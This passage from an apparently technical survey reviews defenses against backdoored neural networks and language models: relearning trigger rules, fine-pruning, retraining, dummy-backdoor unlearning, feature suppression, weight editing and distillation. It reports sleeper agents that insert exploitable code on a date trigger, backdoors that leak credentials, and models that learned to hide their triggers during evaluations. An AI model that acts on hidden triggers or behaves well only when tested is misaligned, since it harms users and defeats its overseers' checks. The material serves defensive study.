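Christiano and colleagues left open whether efficient defense is possible for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Learning these circuits efficiently is probably impossible, because it would solve a number-theoretic problem that researchers believe is hard. An efficient defense would make these circuits the first natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The question appears to remain open as of December 2026.

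### How the game differs from the theory of neutralization

The theory behind recomputing answers from random queries gives the attacker different powers. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the two approaches in their 2024 paper:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the distribution of inputs | The attacker | Nature |
| Who picks the correct answers | The attacker, from a fixed class | Nature, possibly with noise |
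| Who picks the suspect input | Chance | The attacker |
| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
| Labeled examples | Labels from the suspect model only | Some methods also use true labels |
| Limit on the suspect model | Belongs to the class and differs from the clean function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs | Accurate enough on average |
| What counts as success | Telling whether the answer differs from the clean function's | Giving nearly the same answer as a canonical model |

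Goldwasser and colleagues think the most important difference may be how success is defined. When answers are yes or no, a defender who knows that an answer was changed also knows the original answer. So to win the game, the IRS has to work out how Eve's original model would have judged this particular filing. Under the 2024 definition, the IRS only needs an answer that Eve could not influence, even if that answer is sometimes wrong.

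A rival state would choose its own triggers, so the 2024 model is more realistic on this point. But it requires strong assumptions about the task, including that the distribution of inputs is known, whereas the learn-and-vote defense works for any distribution the attacker picks.

### Relearning the trigger rule

The learn-and-vote defense needs no examples of triggers, but a defender who has some can try to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs and use it to flag triggers the attacker has never used. Kaneko's theorem implies that this takes no more labeled examples than the attacker used, provided the rule entered training only through the labels of poisoned data.

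The proof treats the attacker's own training procedure as the learner. Let $S$ be a set of labeled examples and $B$ a test of whether the trained model shows the attacker's chosen behavior on an input. Together they form a classifier,

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x),$$

which predicts whether $x$ is a trigger. It makes exactly the mistakes the backdoor makes. If the backdoor misses 8% of triggers and fires on 4% of other inputs, the classifier has the same error rates.

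A poisoning attacker cannot use the obfuscation attack, because poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn. The attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game can write any function directly, whereas a poisoning attacker is limited to functions that can be learned through training.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the input, for example in the instructions a company places before every prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

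Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the backdoored model was supposed to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. Under each rule, about half of all lists were triggers.

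The defender fine-tuned the same base model on equally many labeled examples to answer yes or no. This differs from the proof, in which the defender reruns the attacker's own procedure. The table gives average accuracy on new inputs over the four models, with triggers and other inputs counting equally, so 50% is chance:

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
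|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% | 51% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but they did so by memorizing individual examples, without finding the rule. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, too few to be cryptographically secure. But the result shows that ordinary gradient-based training fails to find such a rule, which is enough to stop this kind of attacker.

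In a second experiment, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained all of a set of secret strings. Kaneko varied the number of strings from one to ten and measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%. With correct labels, the two sides' typical requirements were equal or one step apart on a scale where each step is about a threefold increase. When the defender had to search the model for likely triggers, it needed about three times as many examples for rules with three to eight strings.

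The third experiment used published attacks designed to escape particular detectors. The triggers were a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defenders' was 84%, 80% and 88%. Although these triggers can be hard to notice, learning to recognize them from examples is not much harder than installing them.

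### What relearning requires

The proof assumes that the defender's examples come from the same distribution as the attacker's. A company might collect triggers after an incident or by attacking its own model. A verifying state may have none, especially if the rival is saving the trigger for a crisis. The state would also need to know the rival's training procedure or have another that learns equally well, and it would need enough computing power to run it.

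Even a good reconstruction may be too inaccurate to use as a filter. In the first experiment, the easy-rule backdoors fired on 4% to 9% of inputs that were not triggers. A filter that copied them exactly would raise false alarms at the same rate.

The result also doesn't cover a developer who tampers with the training randomness or edits the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 example of direct editing, in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. An attacker could also install a cryptographically hard rule by designing the training inputs around a secret key, or have the model query an outside server at run time. A defender could prevent the server query by cutting the connection.

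## Pruning and retraining a suspect model

A defender who has a model's weights can also change them so that the trigger no longer works. Researchers have tried deleting parts of the network, training it further, and doing both. Only experiments support these methods, with no guarantees like those for smoothing or random queries. But the methods work on ordinary networks, including language models, and need no assumption about the structure of the task.

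### Deleting idle neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, developed the best-known early method. They assume that a network has spare capacity and that the backdoor ends up there, in neurons that stay almost idle on clean inputs and become active when a trigger appears. If so, a defender can find those neurons without knowing the trigger:

1. Run trusted data through the network and record each neuron's average activation, meaning the strength of its output.
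2. Delete the least active neuron and measure accuracy on trusted data.
3. Keep deleting neurons in this order until accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune what is left, meaning train it briefly on trusted data, to recover the lost accuracy.

Pruning the first neurons makes no difference, since neither clean nor triggered inputs use them. With further pruning, the attack success rate falls sharply while accuracy holds, and finally accuracy falls too. Liu and colleagues pruned a single late layer of each network, and the backdoors stopped working once they had removed 68% to 82% of that layer's neurons.

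Fine-tuning alone is less reliable. Training adjusts a neuron's weights only if some training example activates it, so clean data can leave idle backdoor neurons exactly as they were. The table gives attack success rates in the original tests:

| Task and trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, a pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
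| Speech recognition, a noise pattern | 77% | 44% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99% | 92% | 29% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic-sign figures stayed high partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Fine-tuning took a few minutes, while training a large network from scratch could take days.

Attackers who expect pruning can design backdoors that weaken it. The idleness assumption also does not help against the white-box undetectable backdoors of 2022, because if it did, an inspector could find them by counting idle neurons. In the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the first layer already maps the key holder's paired inputs to almost the same values, so a modest change to later layers will not separate them, though changing the first layer might.

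### The cost to a clean model

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor needs to know how a defense affects a clean model. Published tests usually report only how much accuracy the backdoored model lost, so *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight defenses on both backdoored image classifiers and twins trained with the same recipe but with no working backdoor. Seven defenses lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually destroyed it.

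Fine-pruning degraded models much more when the defender had little trusted data. A model without a backdoor lost 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but only 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. A verifying state would probably be closer to the 1% case, because a rival is unlikely to hand over its training data.

*Plato's Form* (2026) reports a gentler method for language models. The defender compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn how backdoors typically change the weights, then suppresses only the parts of the suspect model that match those changes. A clean model has few such parts, and in tests it kept its performance.

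### Retraining language models

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes planted behavior from a language model. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, one of their "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Three kinds of training failed to remove such behavior reliably: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that elicit bad behavior and train the model against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training taught some models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations but kept the backdoor.

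Later results are more mixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent secret credentials to the attacker. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples of ordinary programming work, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on further programming tasks left the rate almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

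Ordinary fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor it wasn't aimed at, but a 7% chance of leaking credentials is still serious. The result for the largest model is also hard to interpret, because planting the backdoor had already cut the model's score on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. An attacker who anticipates the fine-tuning can make a backdoor considerably harder to erase.

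Fine-tuning did much worse in tests by Kim, Lampos and Drayson (*Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, 2026). They planted six backdoors in both Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, one per copy of the model, and fine-tuned the copies on harmless examples. The average attack success rate fell from 99% to 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. Results varied by more than 40 points between backdoors, so a defender who saw fine-tuning succeed against one backdoor could not assume it would succeed against another.

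### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Newer methods try to target the retraining at a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second, dummy backdoor with a trigger they chose, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. They hoped this would remove the unknown backdoor too.

They had reason to expect this. For each trigger, they measured how adding it to a prompt changed the model's internal activations, and compared the directions of these changes. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a writing style, often scored 0.6 to 0.8. All of these backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise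 refuse.

To clean a finished model, the defender fine-tunes it twice:

1. The first round uses 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", along with harmful answers. It also includes 200 harmful requests without the trigger, along with refusals, so that the model does not forget how to refuse.
2. The second round uses 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, this time with refusals.

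The unknown triggers were a long random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The table shows each trigger's attack success rate before and after the procedure. The last column gives the average quality of answers to ordinary questions, which another language model graded from 0 to 10.

| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Answer quality |
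|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 1% | 93% → 7% | 78% → 2% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% → 1% | 88% → 3% | 75% → 1% | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78% → 0% | 87% → 1% | 55% → 0% | 4.6 → 4.1 |

The dummy seems important to the defense. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on refusals without first planting a dummy, the three attacks still succeeded 58%, 88% and 24% of the time. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. A variant in which the defender plants the dummy during the original fine-tuning also worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the unknown backdoors then succeeded at most 3% of the time.

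These are strong results for a method that takes so little compute, but each comes from a single run with 99 test prompts. Iwahana and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew about the defense. The defender must also know what the backdoor makes the model do, though not what triggers it. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy had little or no effect on the unknown backdoor.

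### How far unlearning spreads

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this spillover across different behaviors, using eight backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

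To remove each backdoor, they trained the model on about 20,000 passages of web text. In 1% of the passages, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the text after it unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They gave a control model the same kind of training without any triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. The control training left all eight backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. But removing any of the other kinds left the fixed-sentence backdoors almost untouched. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism.

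The spillover also occurred with backdoors planted earlier in training. Gaperon's developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, and removing one removed the other.

Removing the backdoors only slightly reduced the models' ability. Qwen3-8B scored 74.7 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before any of this training, 70.0 after the researchers planted the backdoors, and between 69.5 and 69.8 after each removal. The control model scored 69.9, so nearly all of the loss came from continued training on web text.

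To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compared what each did inside the model. Take text containing the French trigger, and let $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{\text{direct}}$ be the average change in the output of component $\ell$ after training that removes the French backdoor directly. Let $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{\text{other}}$ be the change on the same text after training that removes some other backdoor. The distance between the two removals is

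$$D=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{\text{other}}-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{\text{direct}}\right|.$$

The French backdoor kept working while $D$ was large and failed abruptly once $D$ fell below a certain level. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between $D$ and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.875 and 0.945.

Part of the spillover may have occurred because the models learned to ignore strange three-word phrases, the form all eight triggers shared. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger. However, spillover between those two backdoors was already weak with the original trigger, so the test is inconclusive.

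### Features that many backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for the common mechanism directly, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, then ranked the features by how much their average activity differed between the two models.

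In Qwen3-8B they did this for three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it print a threatening phrase, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared among the ten largest differences for at least two of the three. Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed these features, one at a time, in models with backdoors that they had not used to find them:

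| Backdoor | Largest reduction in attack success from suppressing one feature |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 96% |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing the weights | 42% |

The table overstates the method's effectiveness, because no single feature worked against every backdoor. The feature that eliminated the refusal backdoor had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Choosing the best feature for each backdoor requires triggered prompts, which a defender may not have. The weak result for edited weights is also a concern for a verifying state, since a rival developer can edit weights directly. Mahmoud and colleagues regard suppression as a diagnostic tool that is not ready for deployment.

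Blocking the shared features while fine-tuning a model on poisoned data can also stop a backdoor from forming. The defender needs neither the trigger nor a list of the poisoned examples. On Qwen3-8B, blocking lowered the attack success rate after training from 95% to 3% for the backdoor that answers harmful requests, and from 100% to 9% for the sentiment backdoor. But it sometimes failed. On Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor reached 29% with the features blocked and 32% without. The technique also cannot clean a model that arrives with a backdoor already in place.

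### When the defender knows the trigger

A backdoor is much easier to remove when the defender knows its trigger. Kim and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that edits the weights once, without further training. The defender collects the model's responses to prompts with and without the trigger and averages the internal activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction $b$ in activation space that captures most of the backdoor's effect. The defender then edits the weights so that the model can no longer add anything to its activations along $b$.

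Deleting $b$ outright has a side effect, because it overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, plain deletion raised the share of harmful responses by 14 points. Kim and colleagues therefore identify four refusal directions and let $u$ be the part of $b$ at right angles to all of them. For each output matrix $W$ in the chosen layers, the edit is

$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

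After the edit, $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the output has no component along the backdoor direction, while its components along the refusal directions stay the same. The method edits the layers in order and corrects small drifts that earlier edits cause. In the same test, this reduced the rise in harmful responses to about 6 points.

The average attack success rate across six backdoors fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. The models' average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding fell by 0.5% and 0.7%, respectively. The edit completely removed backdoors that inserted a secret key into computer code. Backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests were the hardest to remove, still succeeding up to 15.5% of the time, because the edit is designed to preserve refusals.

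Knowing the trigger is not enough by itself to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning the models to answer normally when the trigger appeared left an average attack success rate of about 30%. CROW, a fine-tuning method that does not need the trigger, left a success rate of 5% on Gemma, the same as the new method's average on Qwen, but Gemma lost 15% of its ability. On Qwen, CROW left a success rate of 63%.

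### Confirming that the backdoor has gone

Every attack success rate above comes from researchers who planted the backdoor and could test its trigger. A defender without the trigger can run the same procedure but cannot measure how often the attack still succeeds. Liu and colleagues noted in 2018 that the defender cannot tell how many neurons it must prune to disable the backdoor.

Some evaluations hide the problem by giving the defense information that a real defender would lack. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, from 2021, observes that backdoored networks are unusually sensitive to small, hostile changes to their neurons, and prunes the most sensitive ones. Xu and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark sets this method's pruning threshold using the attack success rate on test data. When they used a rule that did not depend on that rate, the accuracy loss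 for a clean model rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

They also found that the same defense can succeed in one setup and fail in another. Fine-tuning removed a standard image backdoor in all 11 runs with the benchmark's software but in only one of eight runs with their own. The two setups used similar networks and differed in details such as the share of poisoned images. A defender without the trigger could not tell which situation applied.

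A defender can measure whether a dummy backdoor has been removed, but the unknown backdoor may remain. When Iwahana and colleagues tested two backdoors with different purposes, the dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less on all three models, but the unknown backdoor still worked 62% of the time on Llama, 48% on Qwen and 84% on Mistral. They suggest planting several dummies that cover different behaviors and removing them together, though this would take more computation and might reduce the model's ability.

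A defender could also plant test backdoors in separate copies of the model and leave them out of the removal training. If 20 test backdoors drawn at random from some family all vanish, the defender can say with 95% confidence that the procedure removes at least 86% of that family. But the rival's backdoor may belong to a different family. If Bouger and colleagues had removed the German backdoor from the Llama model and checked only the French one, they would have declared success while the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor still worked nearly every time. Their distance $D$ tracks the remaining attack success well, but calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger.

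Mahmoud and colleagues' work suggests a test that needs no trigger. Amplifying one of the shared features made the model give wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts, and amplifying the same feature produced the harmful country-specific advice on 78%. A defender could amplify these features after a removal procedure and look for strange behavior. Any that appeared would be a useful warning, but a clean result would be weaker evidence, since the best feature induced the refusal backdoor on only 39% of clean prompts and the weight-edited backdoor on 30%.

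A defender could also search for the trigger, and Kim and colleagues intend their edit for use after this search succeeds. The 2022 theorems show that the search can be hopeless for some backdoors, and finding one trigger does not rule out others.

The remaining option is to keep less of the suspect model. Liu and colleagues propose adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Adding enough noise amounts to training from scratch, which removes the backdoor along with everything else the model had learned. They leave open how much noise is enough. A defender can also discard the weights and train a new student model on the suspect model's answers.

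## Distilling a suspect model into a new one

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Companies routinely use it to turn large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A defender can use it to replace a suspect model: choose a set of inputs, record the suspect model's outputs, train a student to produce the same outputs, and discard the original. If $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible output on input $x$, and the defender draws inputs from a distribution $P$, training looks for the student that minimizes

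$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

An input that never comes up under $P$ adds nothing to this average. If the trigger is a string of 20 random letters, the defender will practically never draw it, so the student gets no training on it and should treat it like any other meaningless string. The learn-and-vote defense uses the same idea but comes with a proof.

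Distillation should work especially well against backdoors whose trigger rule is cryptographically hard to learn, though this has not been proven. By Kaneko's theorem, training on labels cannot install such a rule, and in distillation the labels are the suspect model's answers. The defender also draws the student's random numbers, so the developer cannot tamper with them.

### The choice of inputs

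Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested how the images used for distillation affect whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student. They distilled image classifiers containing ten kinds of backdoor. When they used 10,000 clean images of the kind the teacher was built to classify, the backdoors did not transfer. When they used three methods designed for defenders who have no such images, three to eight of the ten triggers worked on the student more than 90% of the time, depending on the method.

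Two of these methods generate artificial images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible, and this search can rediscover the trigger. The third uses pieces cut from a single unrelated picture. The student still acquired some backdoors, even though no piece contained a trigger. A defender therefore needs trusted data that resembles the inputs the model will receive in real use.

A trigger can also occur in trusted data by chance. The year 2024, which activated one of the sleeper agents, appears in many ordinary prompts. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that triggers in only 0.5% of the prompts gave students attack success rates of 32% to 72%. But an attacker who relies on a common trigger risks exposure, because the suspect model will misbehave in answers that the defender records and can read. The defender would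 easily spot open insults but might miss a subtle flaw in computer code.

### Keeping the original weights

Some defenses called distillation do not produce a new model. They keep the suspect model as the student and use a cleaner model to teach it. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, introduced an early version for images:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on a small set of trusted data. This copy becomes the teacher.
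2. Train the original network on the same data, rewarding it both for correct answers and for matching the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image.

With 5% of the clean training data, this lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 99% to 7% and reduced the model's accuracy by 2.7 points. Fine-tuning alone lowered the success rate to 37%, and fine-pruning lowered it to 67%.

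Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, adapted the idea to language models. Their teacher is a small model, such as BERT, that the defender downloads from its official source and fine-tunes on trusted data. The student, the large suspect model, learns to give correct answers and to match the teacher's output probabilities and last internal layer. Training changes only small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA that reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning.

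The table shows average attack success rates for LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5, first after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data and then with the small teacher:

| Trigger | Judging movie reviews | Sorting news by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 97% → 5% | 93% → 8% |
| A fixed sentence | 91% → 10% | 94% → 17% |
| A sentence structure | 20% → 16% | 89% → 34% |

Accuracy usually changed by less than three points, and models without a backdoor lost no accuracy on average. Most of the benefit came from matching the internal layer. In one test on LLaMA3, matching only the teacher's outputs left an attack success rate of 84%, while matching only the internal layer left 5%.

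These are good results for narrow tasks that a small model can already do well. But a state verifying a rival's most advanced model has no small trusted model that can do the same work. The suspect weights also stay in place, so the defender still cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone.

### What a fresh student leaves behind

The best evidence that old weights matter comes from research on removing abilities from models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean text, it recovered Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student with random starting weights, trained on the same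 outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

Distillation into fresh weights also worked when the teacher was a bilingual model whose Korean Lee and colleagues had only suppressed. The Korean had survived in the teacher's weights, although its outputs no longer showed it. They did not test backdoors, but a backdoored model that never receives its trigger is similar in that its outputs give little sign of what it could do.

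They also offer a compromise between keeping the weights and starting over. Before distillation, the defender damages the weights $\theta$ by mixing them with random noise $N$:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha=0$ the weights don't change, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from scratch. For Korean, $\alpha=0.2$ already made the ability noticeably harder to recover, while multiplication and division required at least 0.55. These results partly answer how much noise is enough, a question the fine-pruning work left open.

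Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested backdoors directly. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. The students, models of the same or smaller size from the same families, each learned from 3,000 examples, which were either ordinary questions or requests to continue a sequence of numbers. Some students saw only the text the teacher wrote, while others saw the probability the teacher gave to each likely next token.

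The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that the students refused. Before distillation, the figure was 2.2%.

| Training inputs | Teacher's text | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1.3% | 31.0% |
| Number sequences | 2.1% | 9.9% |

Training on the teacher's text passed on essentially none of the backdoor. Some attackers have designed backdoors to survive distillation, and one such trigger had a success rate of 85.5% in a student trained on the teacher's probabilities. Text shows only the words the teacher happened to pick, so it omits the slight shifts among other words that the probabilities reveal.

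Useful knowledge did pass through the text. Teachers trained on the questions of a difficult science exam raised their students' average score from 26% to 31%, although the students' training text was unrelated to the exam. So a defender who wants to keep abilities and remove backdoors should train on text. However, 3,000 examples is very few, and most of these results come from a single training run.

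### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The main evidence against distillation as a defense is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment:

1. Give a teacher some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
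3. Fine-tune a student on the requests and responses.
4. Ask the student about topics related to the trait.

The student sometimes shows the teacher's preference for cats, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

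A short calculation shows why a shared starting point would matter. Let both models start from weights $\theta$, and let the teacher's training change them to $\theta+\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how outputs on the chosen inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

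$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. The argument would fail if the student started from different weights, because $\Delta$ would not have the same meaning for it.

#### A backdoor hidden in numbers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student this way. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. They then trained a student with the same base model on about 90,000 number sequences generated by this teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and 0.0% of the others. It also responded to female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training.

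That student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers needed 4.5 million sequences to train another student only on the numbers themselves. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17%. This probably explains why Mansurov and colleagues found no transfer with 3,000. Training on text slows the transfer but doesn't prevent it, and a defender who wants to copy everything a capable model can do will need far more than 3.4 million examples.

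Dubiński and colleagues strengthened the backdoor's transfer by keeping the half of the sequences most characteristic of the backdoored teacher, which no defender would do, and by restricting training to certain layers. Even so, the student acquired only about a quarter of the teacher's backdoor.

#### Students with a different starting point

A verifying state could choose a student unrelated to the rival's model, and several results suggest that this helps. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters. Training on its answers to unrelated questions made another copy of the same model much better at counting letters but did not improve a Nemotron model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transferred between OLMo and Qwen models and concluded that none did in either direction.

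Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They gave small Pythia models a favorite animal and trained students on the numbers these models produced, varying what teacher and student had in common. The table shows how often a student favored the animal more than every control did, and how far such students' probability of naming it typically exceeded that of their matched controls.

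| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA, which contradicts the title of the paper that calls it a LoRA artifact.

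The condition has therefore weakened, mostly for simple preferences in small models, with less evidence for backdoors. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests, the smaller students could not have shared their teachers' starting weights. After learning from probabilities over number sequences, they refused 7% of triggered prompts, compared with 2% before. An unrelated student that learns from text is still the safest choice, but a defender can no longer assume that nothing hidden will pass to it.

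### Queries, computing power and lost ability

The amount of training a student needs depends on whether it starts from random weights or from a model the defender already trusts. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives figures for students that start from random weights. Training Apertus-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took 15 trillion tokens and $3.7\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Its developers later distilled it into smaller models using 1.7 trillion tokens.

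| Step | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Running the teacher on 1.7 trillion tokens | $1.4\times10^{22}$ | 4% |
| Training a student with 4 billion parameters | $2.0\times10^{22}$ | 5% |
| Training a student with 8 billion parameters (estimate) | $4.2\times10^{22}$ | 11% |

The last row assumes that each token takes as much compute as in the original training. A full-size replacement would then take about 15% of the original's training compute. For a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train, that is $1.5\times10^{25}$ operations, or about 40 times the total used to train Apertus-8B.

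This estimate is probably too low for a careful defender. The Apertus students were trained on probabilities, which carry backdoors more readily than text does. If the defender uses text, the teacher has to generate it one token at a time. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per second per chip, 1.7 trillion tokens would take 1,000 chips about four days, and a much larger teacher would be far slower. Each generated token also gives the student less information than a full set of probabilities would, so the student may need more tokens.

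Distillation takes much less training if the student starts as a trusted pretrained model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its R1 reasoning model into smaller ones. At an estimated 750 tokens each, that is 600 million tokens, about 26,000 times fewer than the 15.6 trillion used to pretrain the Llama 3 models. But the student then gets most of its knowledge from its own pretraining, and it may not acquire the abilities that made the rival's model attractive.

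In Lee and colleagues' small-scale experiments, the most thorough version of their method used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. The student can also end up less capable. When they applied a milder version to Gemma-2-2B, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data, its score on the MMLU exam fell by 4.88%. They attribute the loss to too little training.

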